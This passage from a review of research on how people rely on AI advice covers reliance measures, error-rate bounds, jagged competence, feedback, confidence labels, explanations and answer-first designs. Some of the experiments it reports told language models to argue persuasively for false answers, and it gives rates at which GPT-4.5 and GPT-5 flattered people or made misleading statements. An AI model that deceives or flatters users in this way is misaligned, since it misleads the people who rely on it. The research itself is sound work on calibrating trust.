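- Rₘ, the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI as often as the real user does, but picks the best cases for it

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose Cara and the agent disagree on another 100 two-option questions, each worth one point. Sixty are about policy wording, where the agent is right 90% of the time, and 40 are about what happened in her house, where it is right 30% of the time. A user who always followed the agent would score 54 + 12 = 66. An ideal user would follow it only on wording and score 54 + 28 = 82.

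Cara follows the agent on 50 of the wording questions and 20 of the house questions, and scores 66. An ideal user who had to follow it 70 times would choose all 60 wording questions and 10 house questions, and score 78. Cara's reliance loss is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, and her discrimination loss is 12/16, or 0.75. The two losses add up to 1, so she gains nothing from using her own judgement as well as the agent's. Learning which questions to follow the agent on would help her more than following it less often.

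Even the ideal user accepts six wrong answers about wording. These count as overreliance in the two-by-two table, although accepting them was the best decision given the evidence. Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for following the AI more often than the ideal user would.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment, in which Bansal and others had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but this did little harm to their performance, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

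The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is a different document. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume the ideal user has hindsight, which makes discrimination loss look larger, though their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead. The fractions also become unstable when R is close to R₀. In a hotel-review experiment they also reanalysed, the AI was consistently better than the participants, so even an ideal user had little to gain from combining the two sets of judgements.

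### Summaries and chains of actions

These measures suit tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that most experiments use such tasks, whereas AI-generated text often has no fixed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer.

Suppose an agent summarises a policy in 20 statements, and 18 are right. An owner who accepts the summary accepts something partly right, which fits neither row of the table. A researcher can score each statement separately, but a wrong page number then counts as much as a wrong exclusion unless the researcher weights each error by the harm it could do. An exclusion missing from the summary is harder to score because the owner has no statement to accept or overrule, so the researcher has to list beforehand what the summary should contain.

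Often the user has no first answer either. People ask for a summary because they haven't read the policy, and making them write their own first would defeat the purpose. Without a first answer, researchers can't calculate weight of advice, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or Guo and colleagues' two losses. They could ask a narrower question before and after the owner reads the summary, such as whether the policy covers slow leaks, but that question may change how the owner reads.

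Signal detection analysis doesn't require users to give their own answer before seeing the machine's, but the usual calculation treats each output as a separate case. If an agent preparing an insurance claim enters the wrong date for a leak and copies it into seven later steps, the researcher could count one error or eight. Timing also matters, because a homeowner who notices the wrong date before the agent files the claim avoids having to correct it afterwards.

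For both summaries and agents, a researcher can plant errors and count how many the user finds and how many correct statements or steps the user rejects. The researcher can also record whether the user finds each error before the agent acts on it. The counts estimate d and f directly, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own.

### Stated trust and reliance

Asking users how much they trust an AI is easier than any of this, but their answers predict their behaviour poorly. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong in four of 15 cases. The correlation between their scores on a trust questionnaire afterwards and how often they had agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the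 variation in agreement. About half of the participants had given a first answer before seeing the advice. Among them, the correlation between trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it was also 0.25.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link. Scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with following its advice, so they account for only about 18% of the variation between people.

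The behavioural measures also have weaknesses. Spillner and colleagues note that a high agreement rate may only mean that the user and the AI tend to reach the same answers independently. With 15 cases per person, each switch rate is based on few disagreements, so chance would weaken its correlation with trust. The true correlation may be stronger than 0.25, but a questionnaire is still a poor way to predict what a particular user will do.

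A trust score also can't show whether trust is calibrated. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the average trust score was 3.22 out of 5 and the AI was right 73% of the time, but there is no way to tell whether 3.22 is too high or too low for that AI. Researchers can instead ask users how many of the AI's next 100 answers will be right, compare that estimate with the AI's record, and separately measure which answers users accept.

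## Learning how reliable an AI system is from experience

To apply the rule for checking, users must estimate p, the chance that an output is right, and most have little besides their own experience to base the estimate on. The homeowner with the leaking pipe may have asked the agent a dozen questions about the policy and noticed nothing wrong. That is weak evidence of reliability unless the homeowner found out whether the answers were right, and it helps with the next question only if that question resembles the earlier ones.

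### What a run of clean checks can establish

Suppose the owner picks 30 of the agent's answers at random, checks each one thoroughly against the policy and finds no errors. An agent with an error rate of 5% would pass this test about 21% of the time, so the owner can't conclude that the agent is always right. In general, if the error rate is e, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − e)^n. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for e:

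(1 − e)^n = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

| Clean checks in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If an owner checks 30 of an agent's outputs and finds no errors, the agent's true error rate could still be nearly 10%. If the owner finds one error among the 30, the rate could be as high as about 15%.

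The bound is a pessimistic figure rather than a best guess. If the owner began by considering every error rate equally likely, the average estimate after n clean checks is 1/(n + 2), or about 3% after 30. The rule for checking uses this average because expected losses rise in proportion to the error rate. In the first insurance example, with $4,000 at stake, checking was cheaper than accepting unless the error rate was below about 1%. Few people will ask an agent enough insurance questions to bring the average estimate down to 1%, which takes 98 clean checks, or to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, which takes 299.

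The calculation also assumes that a check never misses an error. If the owner's checks catch only 60% of errors, 30 checks that find none are consistent with an error rate of about 16%.

The bound also assumes that the owner chose the answers at random from the kind they will rely on later. An owner who checks only answers that look odd will miss the convincing errors. Errors must also be independent. If the 30 answers came from five policies, and the agent reads each policy either well or badly throughout, the owner has in effect made five checks, and the bound is 45%.

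### Why success on one task says little about another

AI systems can do well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same to the user. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier" or "jagged intelligence". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) credits the second term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In a field experiment that Gans cites, AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

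The causes of jagged competence are not well understood. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls the pattern "easy to observe and hard to explain", because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a large system carries out. Its experiments used a small task with known steps. The trained networks' error on ordinary inputs was less than a thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set, but the networks still failed on specially constructed inputs.

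Gans offers a simple mathematical model of what this does to users. He represents possible questions as positions on a line and the AI's knowledge as points scattered along it. Between two known points the AI has to estimate, and its expected squared error is

(distance to the known point on one side × distance to the one on the other) / distance between the two points

The AI's error halfway between two known points is 0.5 if the gap between them is 2 long, and 2 if the gap is 8 long. Suppose short and long gaps alternate. The average gap is 5, but long gaps cover 80% of the line, so the gap around a randomly chosen question has an average length of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. An evaluation that counts every gap equally will therefore make the AI look more reliable than its users find it. Doubling the number of known points reduces the errors by shortening the gaps to 1 and 4, but 80% of questions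 still fall in the longer gaps.

Gans assumes in his model that users' questions are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask common questions, and AI systems know most about those, users may see fewer errors than the model predicts. But Gans's more general point doesn't depend on that assumption. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system will answer a particular question correctly unless the user knows where its weak areas are. He also shows that learning where they are is slow when questions differ in many ways.

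People generalise from one of an AI's answers to others, sometimes wrongly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated how likely an AI was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns that did not always match what the AI could do.

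A better AI can give its users worse results if they overestimate what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognizes the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who assumes the second model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, gets wrong answers a third of the time. When Vafa and colleagues tested real models, the more capable ones could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes would have serious consequences. The models tested, which included GPT-4, are now old, so the ranking may have changed.

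People also seem to expect an AI's ability to vary less across topics than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Those who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and the other person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to differ less from topic to topic.

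Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. People can therefore learn from a record when they get results promptly, but these participants saw results for 48 to 72 questions before their estimates settled.

The insurance owner therefore needs a separate record for each of the agent's tasks, which makes each record shorter. If the owner divides 30 clean checks equally among finding clauses, reading exclusions and filling in forms, each task has 10 checks and the upper bound on its error rate is 26%.

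### How people react to errors on easy and hard tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults that tested whether mistakes on easy tasks damage trust more than mistakes on hard ones. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity. The researchers randomly varied whether the tool got one, three or five wrong, and whether the errors fell on the simplest or most complex diagrams.

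Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the price and received 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. This procedure rewards people for bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure how much they were willing to rely on the tool.

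Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about their average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that comparison, participants reacted weakly to the differences in error rate. The comparison is inexact because some participants may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted their own ability to write the instructions.

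The difficulty of the failed tasks had little effect on bids. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, because in earlier studies people thought an AI was less accurate when it failed at something easy. They had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

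Two other results suggest that errors on easy tasks may still matter. Participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them fell somewhat more after errors on simple diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to see. Their participants could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams about as easily as they could learn that it failed on complex ones. An agent's errors on insurance policies may depend on something much harder to see, such as an endorsement at the back that changes a definition at the front.

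### What people learn with and without feedback

Users who never find out which of an AI system's answers were right may learn nothing about its reliability, even from a long record of answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments on this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

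The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. The first four conversations established its track record. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of them. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's initial answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

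In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students received no such feedback. Both ended with a question the student had been unsure about. In the third, researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the last conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The fourth experiment was online, with 386 adults. Of these, 263 received advice from either a language model or another participant, and all 263 received feedback.

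The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation. The third experiment also tested a bare one-line hint, which is not in the table.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
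| 3, AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who got feedback followed the AI with a good record much more often than the AI with a bad one, but the record made no clear difference to people who got none. In the third experiment, people without feedback followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the always-right AI 38% of the time, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

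The third experiment also measured overreliance, since 67% of these participants gave up a right answer they had been confident in because an adviser with a perfect record argued for a wrong one. Feedback on how often the adviser was right hadn't taught them to recognise a wrong answer. A perfect record over four questions is also weak evidence, because the upper bound on the error rate is still 53%.

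Some people relied on the AI even when they knew its record was bad. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. Someone who started out thinking every level of reliability was equally likely would now give that adviser a one-in-six chance of being right, and should have kept their own answer. Participants may have started with a higher opinion of AI. In the fourth experiment, when they disagreed with the AI in the first conversation, before it had any record, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it when they see errors. A good record may still add some trust. In an exploratory comparison that balanced true and false claims, it raised switching from 74% to 90%.

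Without feedback, people sometimes noticed errors but didn't use them to judge the adviser. In the early conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also said afterwards that the always-right adviser made fewer errors. Yet by the last conversation they followed both about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

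Across conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A good record made the AI significantly more persuasive but not the humans, perhaps because the humans often couldn't explain why an answer was right. When the humans had to argue for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

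These experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. Participants were not paid for accuracy, so they may have thought less carefully than someone with a repair bill at stake. Every question had two options, so no answer could be partly right. The researchers told the AI to argue a side, whereas an insurance agent's errors are usually unintended. Jones and colleagues note that AI might be even more persuasive when it argues for an answer it selected itself. All five conversations took place in one session, so months of use might have a different effect. The fourth experiment always gave feedback, so the evidence about what happens without it comes entirely from students at one university.

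### Why household paperwork teaches slowly

Household paperwork rarely gives the prompt and certain feedback that these participants received. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback can arrive late, have several possible causes or never arrive, and all three can happen to the insurance owner. If the agent reports that the policy covers the leak, the insurer's refusal may come months later. The insurer might have refused because the agent misread an exclusion, or because a photograph was missing or the claim was late. If the agent reports that the policy doesn't cover the leak, the owner may never file a claim, and so never learn that the insurer would have paid.

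The owner's record of the agent's mistakes can be biased, because the owner eventually hears about some of the times it wrongly promises cover but hardly any of the times it wrongly rules cover out. The agent may therefore seem to err towards promising cover even if it makes both mistakes equally often.

Users learn even more slowly how reliable an agent is at preparing tax returns, because most people file once a year and may hear nothing about a mistake. Suppose the tax office notices 2% of an agent's errors. An agent that made an error in every return would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without a notice. A year without a notice is therefore not equivalent to a check that found no errors. A notice does not always mean the agent was wrong either, since an employer might have reported the wrong income.

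The AI model may also have changed by the time the result arrives. A provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or appearance, and the owner's record then describes a system they no longer use. Strictly, the count of clean checks goes back to zero. The old record is still some evidence if the new version is similar, but a model that is better on average isn't necessarily better at the owner's task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites research in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks.

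Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when it argued for a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%. Someone who had learned to treat GPT-4.5's flattery as a warning sign would have seen that sign less often with GPT-5.

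Owners can get faster feedback by testing the agent on settled claims. They could give it the policy and the facts of an old claim, leave out the insurer's decision, and compare the agent's answer with that decision. Repeating the test after an update would show whether the new version still gets those claims right. But few households have more than a handful of settled claims, and five correct answers are consistent with an error rate of up to 45%.

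### How people say they adjust after errors

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such systems, 68% said they had come across hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible), 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. The last two groups may have accepted some hallucinations without noticing.

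Errors didn't usually make people reject the AI altogether. About half (49%) said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large drop apparently lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them had been using ChatGPT to summarise texts and now wondered whether to stop.

Of the participants, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they checked more when a mistake would have worse consequences. One trusted the answers completely if an error didn't matter, but only 70–80% if the information had to be right. These adjustments are mostly changes in reliance rather than in trust. People who use agents can also adjust how closely they supervise the work.

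Some participants checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. This saves time, but a user who does this will miss errors that look convincing, so the AI will seem more reliable than it is.

People may also overstate how much they check AI output. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. But some participants in Ryser and colleagues' own survey contradicted themselves, saying both that they always verified what the AI told them and that they accepted its summaries uncritically.

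## What confidence statements, explanations and warnings do to users' judgement

Users learn slowly from experience, so they also judge each answer by signals that come with it, such as a confidence score, a phrase like "I'm not sure", an explanation or a link to a source. Designers can add a warning, or ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Most of these measures change how many outputs people accept. To reduce both overreliance and underreliance, a measure has to improve discrimination, which is the user's ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

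### Numerical confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers with that score are right. Suppose an agent answers 60 questions about insurance policies with 95% confidence and another 40 with 70% confidence. Its scores are calibrated if 57 of the 60 answers and 28 of the 40 are right.

Scores like these give the owner an estimate of p for each answer. In this example, 12 of the agent's 15 errors are among the 40 less confident answers. An owner with time to check 40 answers would come across 12 errors by choosing those, but about six by choosing at random.

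Calibrated confidence scores don't always help users decide which answers to check. If an agent gave 100 answers, all at 85% confidence, and got 85 right, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but the same for right and wrong answers.

Overconfident scores can lead the owner to the wrong decision. In the first insurance example, with $4,000 at stake, the agent might state 95% confidence in its report when such reports are right only 80% of the time. An owner who believes the score will check the report, at a true expected cost of $343, although waiting for the insurer would cost only $160.

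*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of misleading confidence statements. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each. For each one, they answered, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was reversed on seven and medium on five.

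People's final answers were 20 percentage points more accurate than their first ones when the confidence label fitted the advice, and about 2 points more accurate when it was misleading. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the odds ratio for rejecting right advice was 0.54 when the label fitted and 6.29 when the advice came with low confidence. A ratio of 1 means they rejected right advice as often as they accepted it.

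Participants' own ability to tell good advice from bad may have contributed little to this result. Someone who followed the advice when confidence was high and ignored it when confidence was low would do well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed some of the mismatches, since participants rated the advice slightly more useful when the confidence label fitted. But they rated it much more useful when confidence was high than when it was low, whether or not the confidence was justified.

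A real confidence score would probably produce a gap of less than 20 points. The experiment's "calibrated" labels separated right advice from wrong perfectly, whereas a fifth of answers with a calibrated score of 80% are wrong. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Srinivasan and Thomason used more realistic scores in their diagnosis experiment. For each case, they drew a confidence score between 50% and 95%, then set the assistant to be right with that probability. The doctors saw a calibrated score with every recommendation but still accepted wrong advice more often when their trust was high. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of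 their decisions. When outputs had similar scores, people couldn't tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

A confidence score takes almost no time to read, so an accurate one is worth having. It is most useful for deciding which answers to check. The user still needs another way to find the errors among answers with the same score.

### Worded uncertainty and confident answers

Agents often express uncertainty in words, which are harder than numbers to use in the rule for checking. "I'm not sure" could mean a 40% chance of being right or an 80% chance. Even researchers disagree about such terms. Fregosi and colleagues mention one study that treated 75% as high confidence and another that treated it as medium.

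The phrase "I'm not sure" can help users if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and adds the phrase to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Of 100 answers, 15 will include the phrase, and six of those will be wrong, compared with only four of the other 85. If the agent added the phrase to every answer, users would have more reason for doubt but no better idea of which answers to check.

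Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that phrases that express uncertainty can help them judge it better (UC Irvine, 2025). *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) argues that such phrases also motivate people to verify an answer. Its online experiment with 196 people and field study with 145 found positive effects on user experience.

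In these studies, people who verified an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked information sources, although they found the process more seamless. This doesn't show that explanations are the better check, because people who find that a source supports an answer have good reason to trust that answer more. Self-reported reliance also doesn't show whether the answers people rejected were wrong.

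An AI's answer can also raise people's confidence by more than it raises their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people. Among those who saw a language model's answer, average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0%, while confidence in their own answers rose from 66.7% to 77.7%. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9% and confidence from 68.5% to 84.5%, so the gap between the two grew from about 6 points to about 15.

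People may also respond to an answer's style. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a chatbot's warm tone nudged people to trust it when they were uncertain. Most participants (87%) used at least one fact-checking tool, but those with high trust often went back to the same chatbot to verify its answers. Participants also tended to settle for a single source that agreed with the chatbot. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic. These findings suggest that fluent writing can increase acceptance, but they don't separate the effect of fluency from that of length or content.

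### Explanations and source passages

An explanation might help a user find an error, because a faulty step can be easier to spot than a faulty conclusion, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written explanations with the full source document and with passages retrieved from it.

The 162 participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three news articles about conservation research, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last saw a language model's explanation.

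Passages and explanations both saved time. Correct judgements took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 with passages and 25.4 with explanations. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The groups differed much more in how often they accepted answers. People accepted 71.5% with the full article, 64.7% with passages and 86.5% with explanations. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group, these averages imply roughly the following results for every 100 answers:

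| Aid | Time in minutes | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | Right answers rejected, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 76 | 8 | 6 |
| Retrieved passages | 55 | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 42 | 18 | 1 |

The implied detection rate for wrong answers is about 74% with the full article, 81% with passages and 40% with explanations. Irons and colleagues confirmed that people with explanations were significantly worse at judging wrong answers. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection, the total loss with explanations is more than twice that with either of the other aids.

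The explanations seem to have made people readier to accept answers, with little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Estimated sensitivity (d′), which measures that ability, is about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. The threshold for accepting an answer (c) falls from −0.35 with the full article to −1.15 with explanations. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages. They also suggest that the retrieved passages didn't improve sensitivity over the full article, although people reached about the same level in less time.

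People are unlikely to notice this effect in themselves. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The group given explanations trusted the AI's answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the group given the full article and 4.3 for the group given passages.

For short facts, such as a study's location, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For lists and summaries, people with explanations accepted more answers than the other groups and were less accurate than people with the full article. Explanations may therefore be riskier when answers are longer. But the lists and summaries also required people to combine information from several parts of the article, so length may not be the cause.

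The experiment was a hard test for explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Explanations from a model told to look for errors might have worked better.

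The detection rates also apply only to people who look at the aid, because Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses to an article if the person hadn't opened the aid often enough. In ordinary use, some people will never open the source.

An explanation is weak evidence if the system could have produced an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. The odds that an answer is right should change as follows:

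new odds = old odds × P(such an explanation | answer right) / P(such an explanation | answer wrong)

Suppose the agent's report about the leaking pipe has a 90% chance of being right. If the agent can explain 95% of its right answers convincingly and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises that chance only to about 90.5%. Now suppose the owner checks the report against the relevant clause and its exclusions, and that such a check supports 90% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. If it supports this report, the chance that the report is right rises to about 98%.

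An explanation from the agent that made the error is an especially weak check because it usually depends on the same reading of the policy. If the agent missed an exclusion for slow leaks, its explanation will leave it out too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* adds that a model's fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

A source helps because the user can compare the answer with something the agent didn't write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case where ChatGPT used the wrong size for a Go board in a puzzle about grains of rice. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked sources, noticed the error and submitted the correct answer. Participants checked sources in seven of the 11 cases where they answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong.

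In four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, the final answer still matched ChatGPT's wrong one. Some links didn't open or led to irrelevant pages, which made one participant less confident. This was a small study of how people behave, so the counts don't measure how much sources help in general. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* summarises related research by Kim and others, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies in an answer reduced reliance on wrong ones. An explanation that contradicts itself can therefore be useful.

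### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs try to make users think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One delayed the recommendation, another let users decide whether to see it, and a third asked for the user's own answer first. As Spillner and colleagues describe the results, answering first reduced overreliance more than showing the recommendation immediately with an explanation. It also lowered people's reported trust.

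Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect on overreliance in their own experiment on predicting graduation. Participants who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction as those who saw the prediction immediately, both with and without explanations.

There was therefore no sign that answering first helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It led to a statistically significant increase in agreement with wrong predictions, while the smaller increase in overall agreement fell just short of significance. It also lengthened the whole study from an average of 13.8 minutes to 16.4, which is about 10 seconds more per case if people spent all the extra time on the 15 cases.

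Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case became more open to the AI's view. The result may not carry over to decisions with real consequences, because the scenario was fictional and nobody learned during the task which answers were right. They also cite a study of veterinary radiologists in which those who gave their own answer first agreed with the AI less often, though some of the advice they rejected may have been right.

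People who judge accurately on their own can still be swayed by bad advice. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes simulated drone warfare experiments by Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and others. Participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' first answers were mostly accurate, but when the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in most cases.

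A first answer is still useful because it shows users when they disagree with the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the first answers people gave before seeing the AI's prediction were right 67% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in only about 57% of disagreements. A user who knew this would have good reason to recheck the student's record before deciding whether to switch.

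Asking people to answer first can also change how explanations affect their trust. Among people who answered first, average reported trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who didn't, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. A designer who tests explanations in one workflow can't assume they will affect trust the same way in the other.

### Support that adapts to the user's trust

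Srinivasan and Thomason tried varying an assistant's support according to how much each participant trusted it. If a participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the assistant explained why its next recommendation might be right. If the rating was above 8, it explained why the recommendation might be wrong. They tested this with doctors making diagnoses and laypeople answering science questions.

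When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing the same explanations in every case worked less well, and doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the idea on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1. There were 30 people in each condition. The table gives results for cases where the user and the AI first disagreed:

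| User's trust | Measure | Usual support | Adaptive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Underreliance plus overreliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The combined figure is evidence that, with adaptive support, people became better at choosing when to switch, although they still made many mistakes. Random switching would give about 100%. The figure was 16.5 points below that with the usual support and 31.8 points below it with adaptive support.

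Making people wait can also help if they can use the time to examine the recommendation. When trust was high, the researchers showed the recommendation, asked people to consider it carefully and prevented them from answering for 10 seconds. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, they delayed the recommendation for 10 seconds and displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. That delay, which gave people nothing to examine, didn't help.

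The adaptive designs delay only some decisions. With supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. If that happened in 10 of 30 cases, it would add two and a half minutes in total.

The method would be hard to use with household paperwork, where quick feedback is rare and few owners will want to keep rating the agent. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from previous cases instead, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with people's ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

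High trust isn't always a problem. If the assistant is much more accurate than the user, a system that raises doubts whenever trust exceeds 8 could lead the user to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing the user's trust with the assistant's actual reliability, but its reliability on a given task is often unknown.

### Warnings and short lessons

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. It can make people more cautious, but it can't help them tell which answers are wrong unless it leads them to check.

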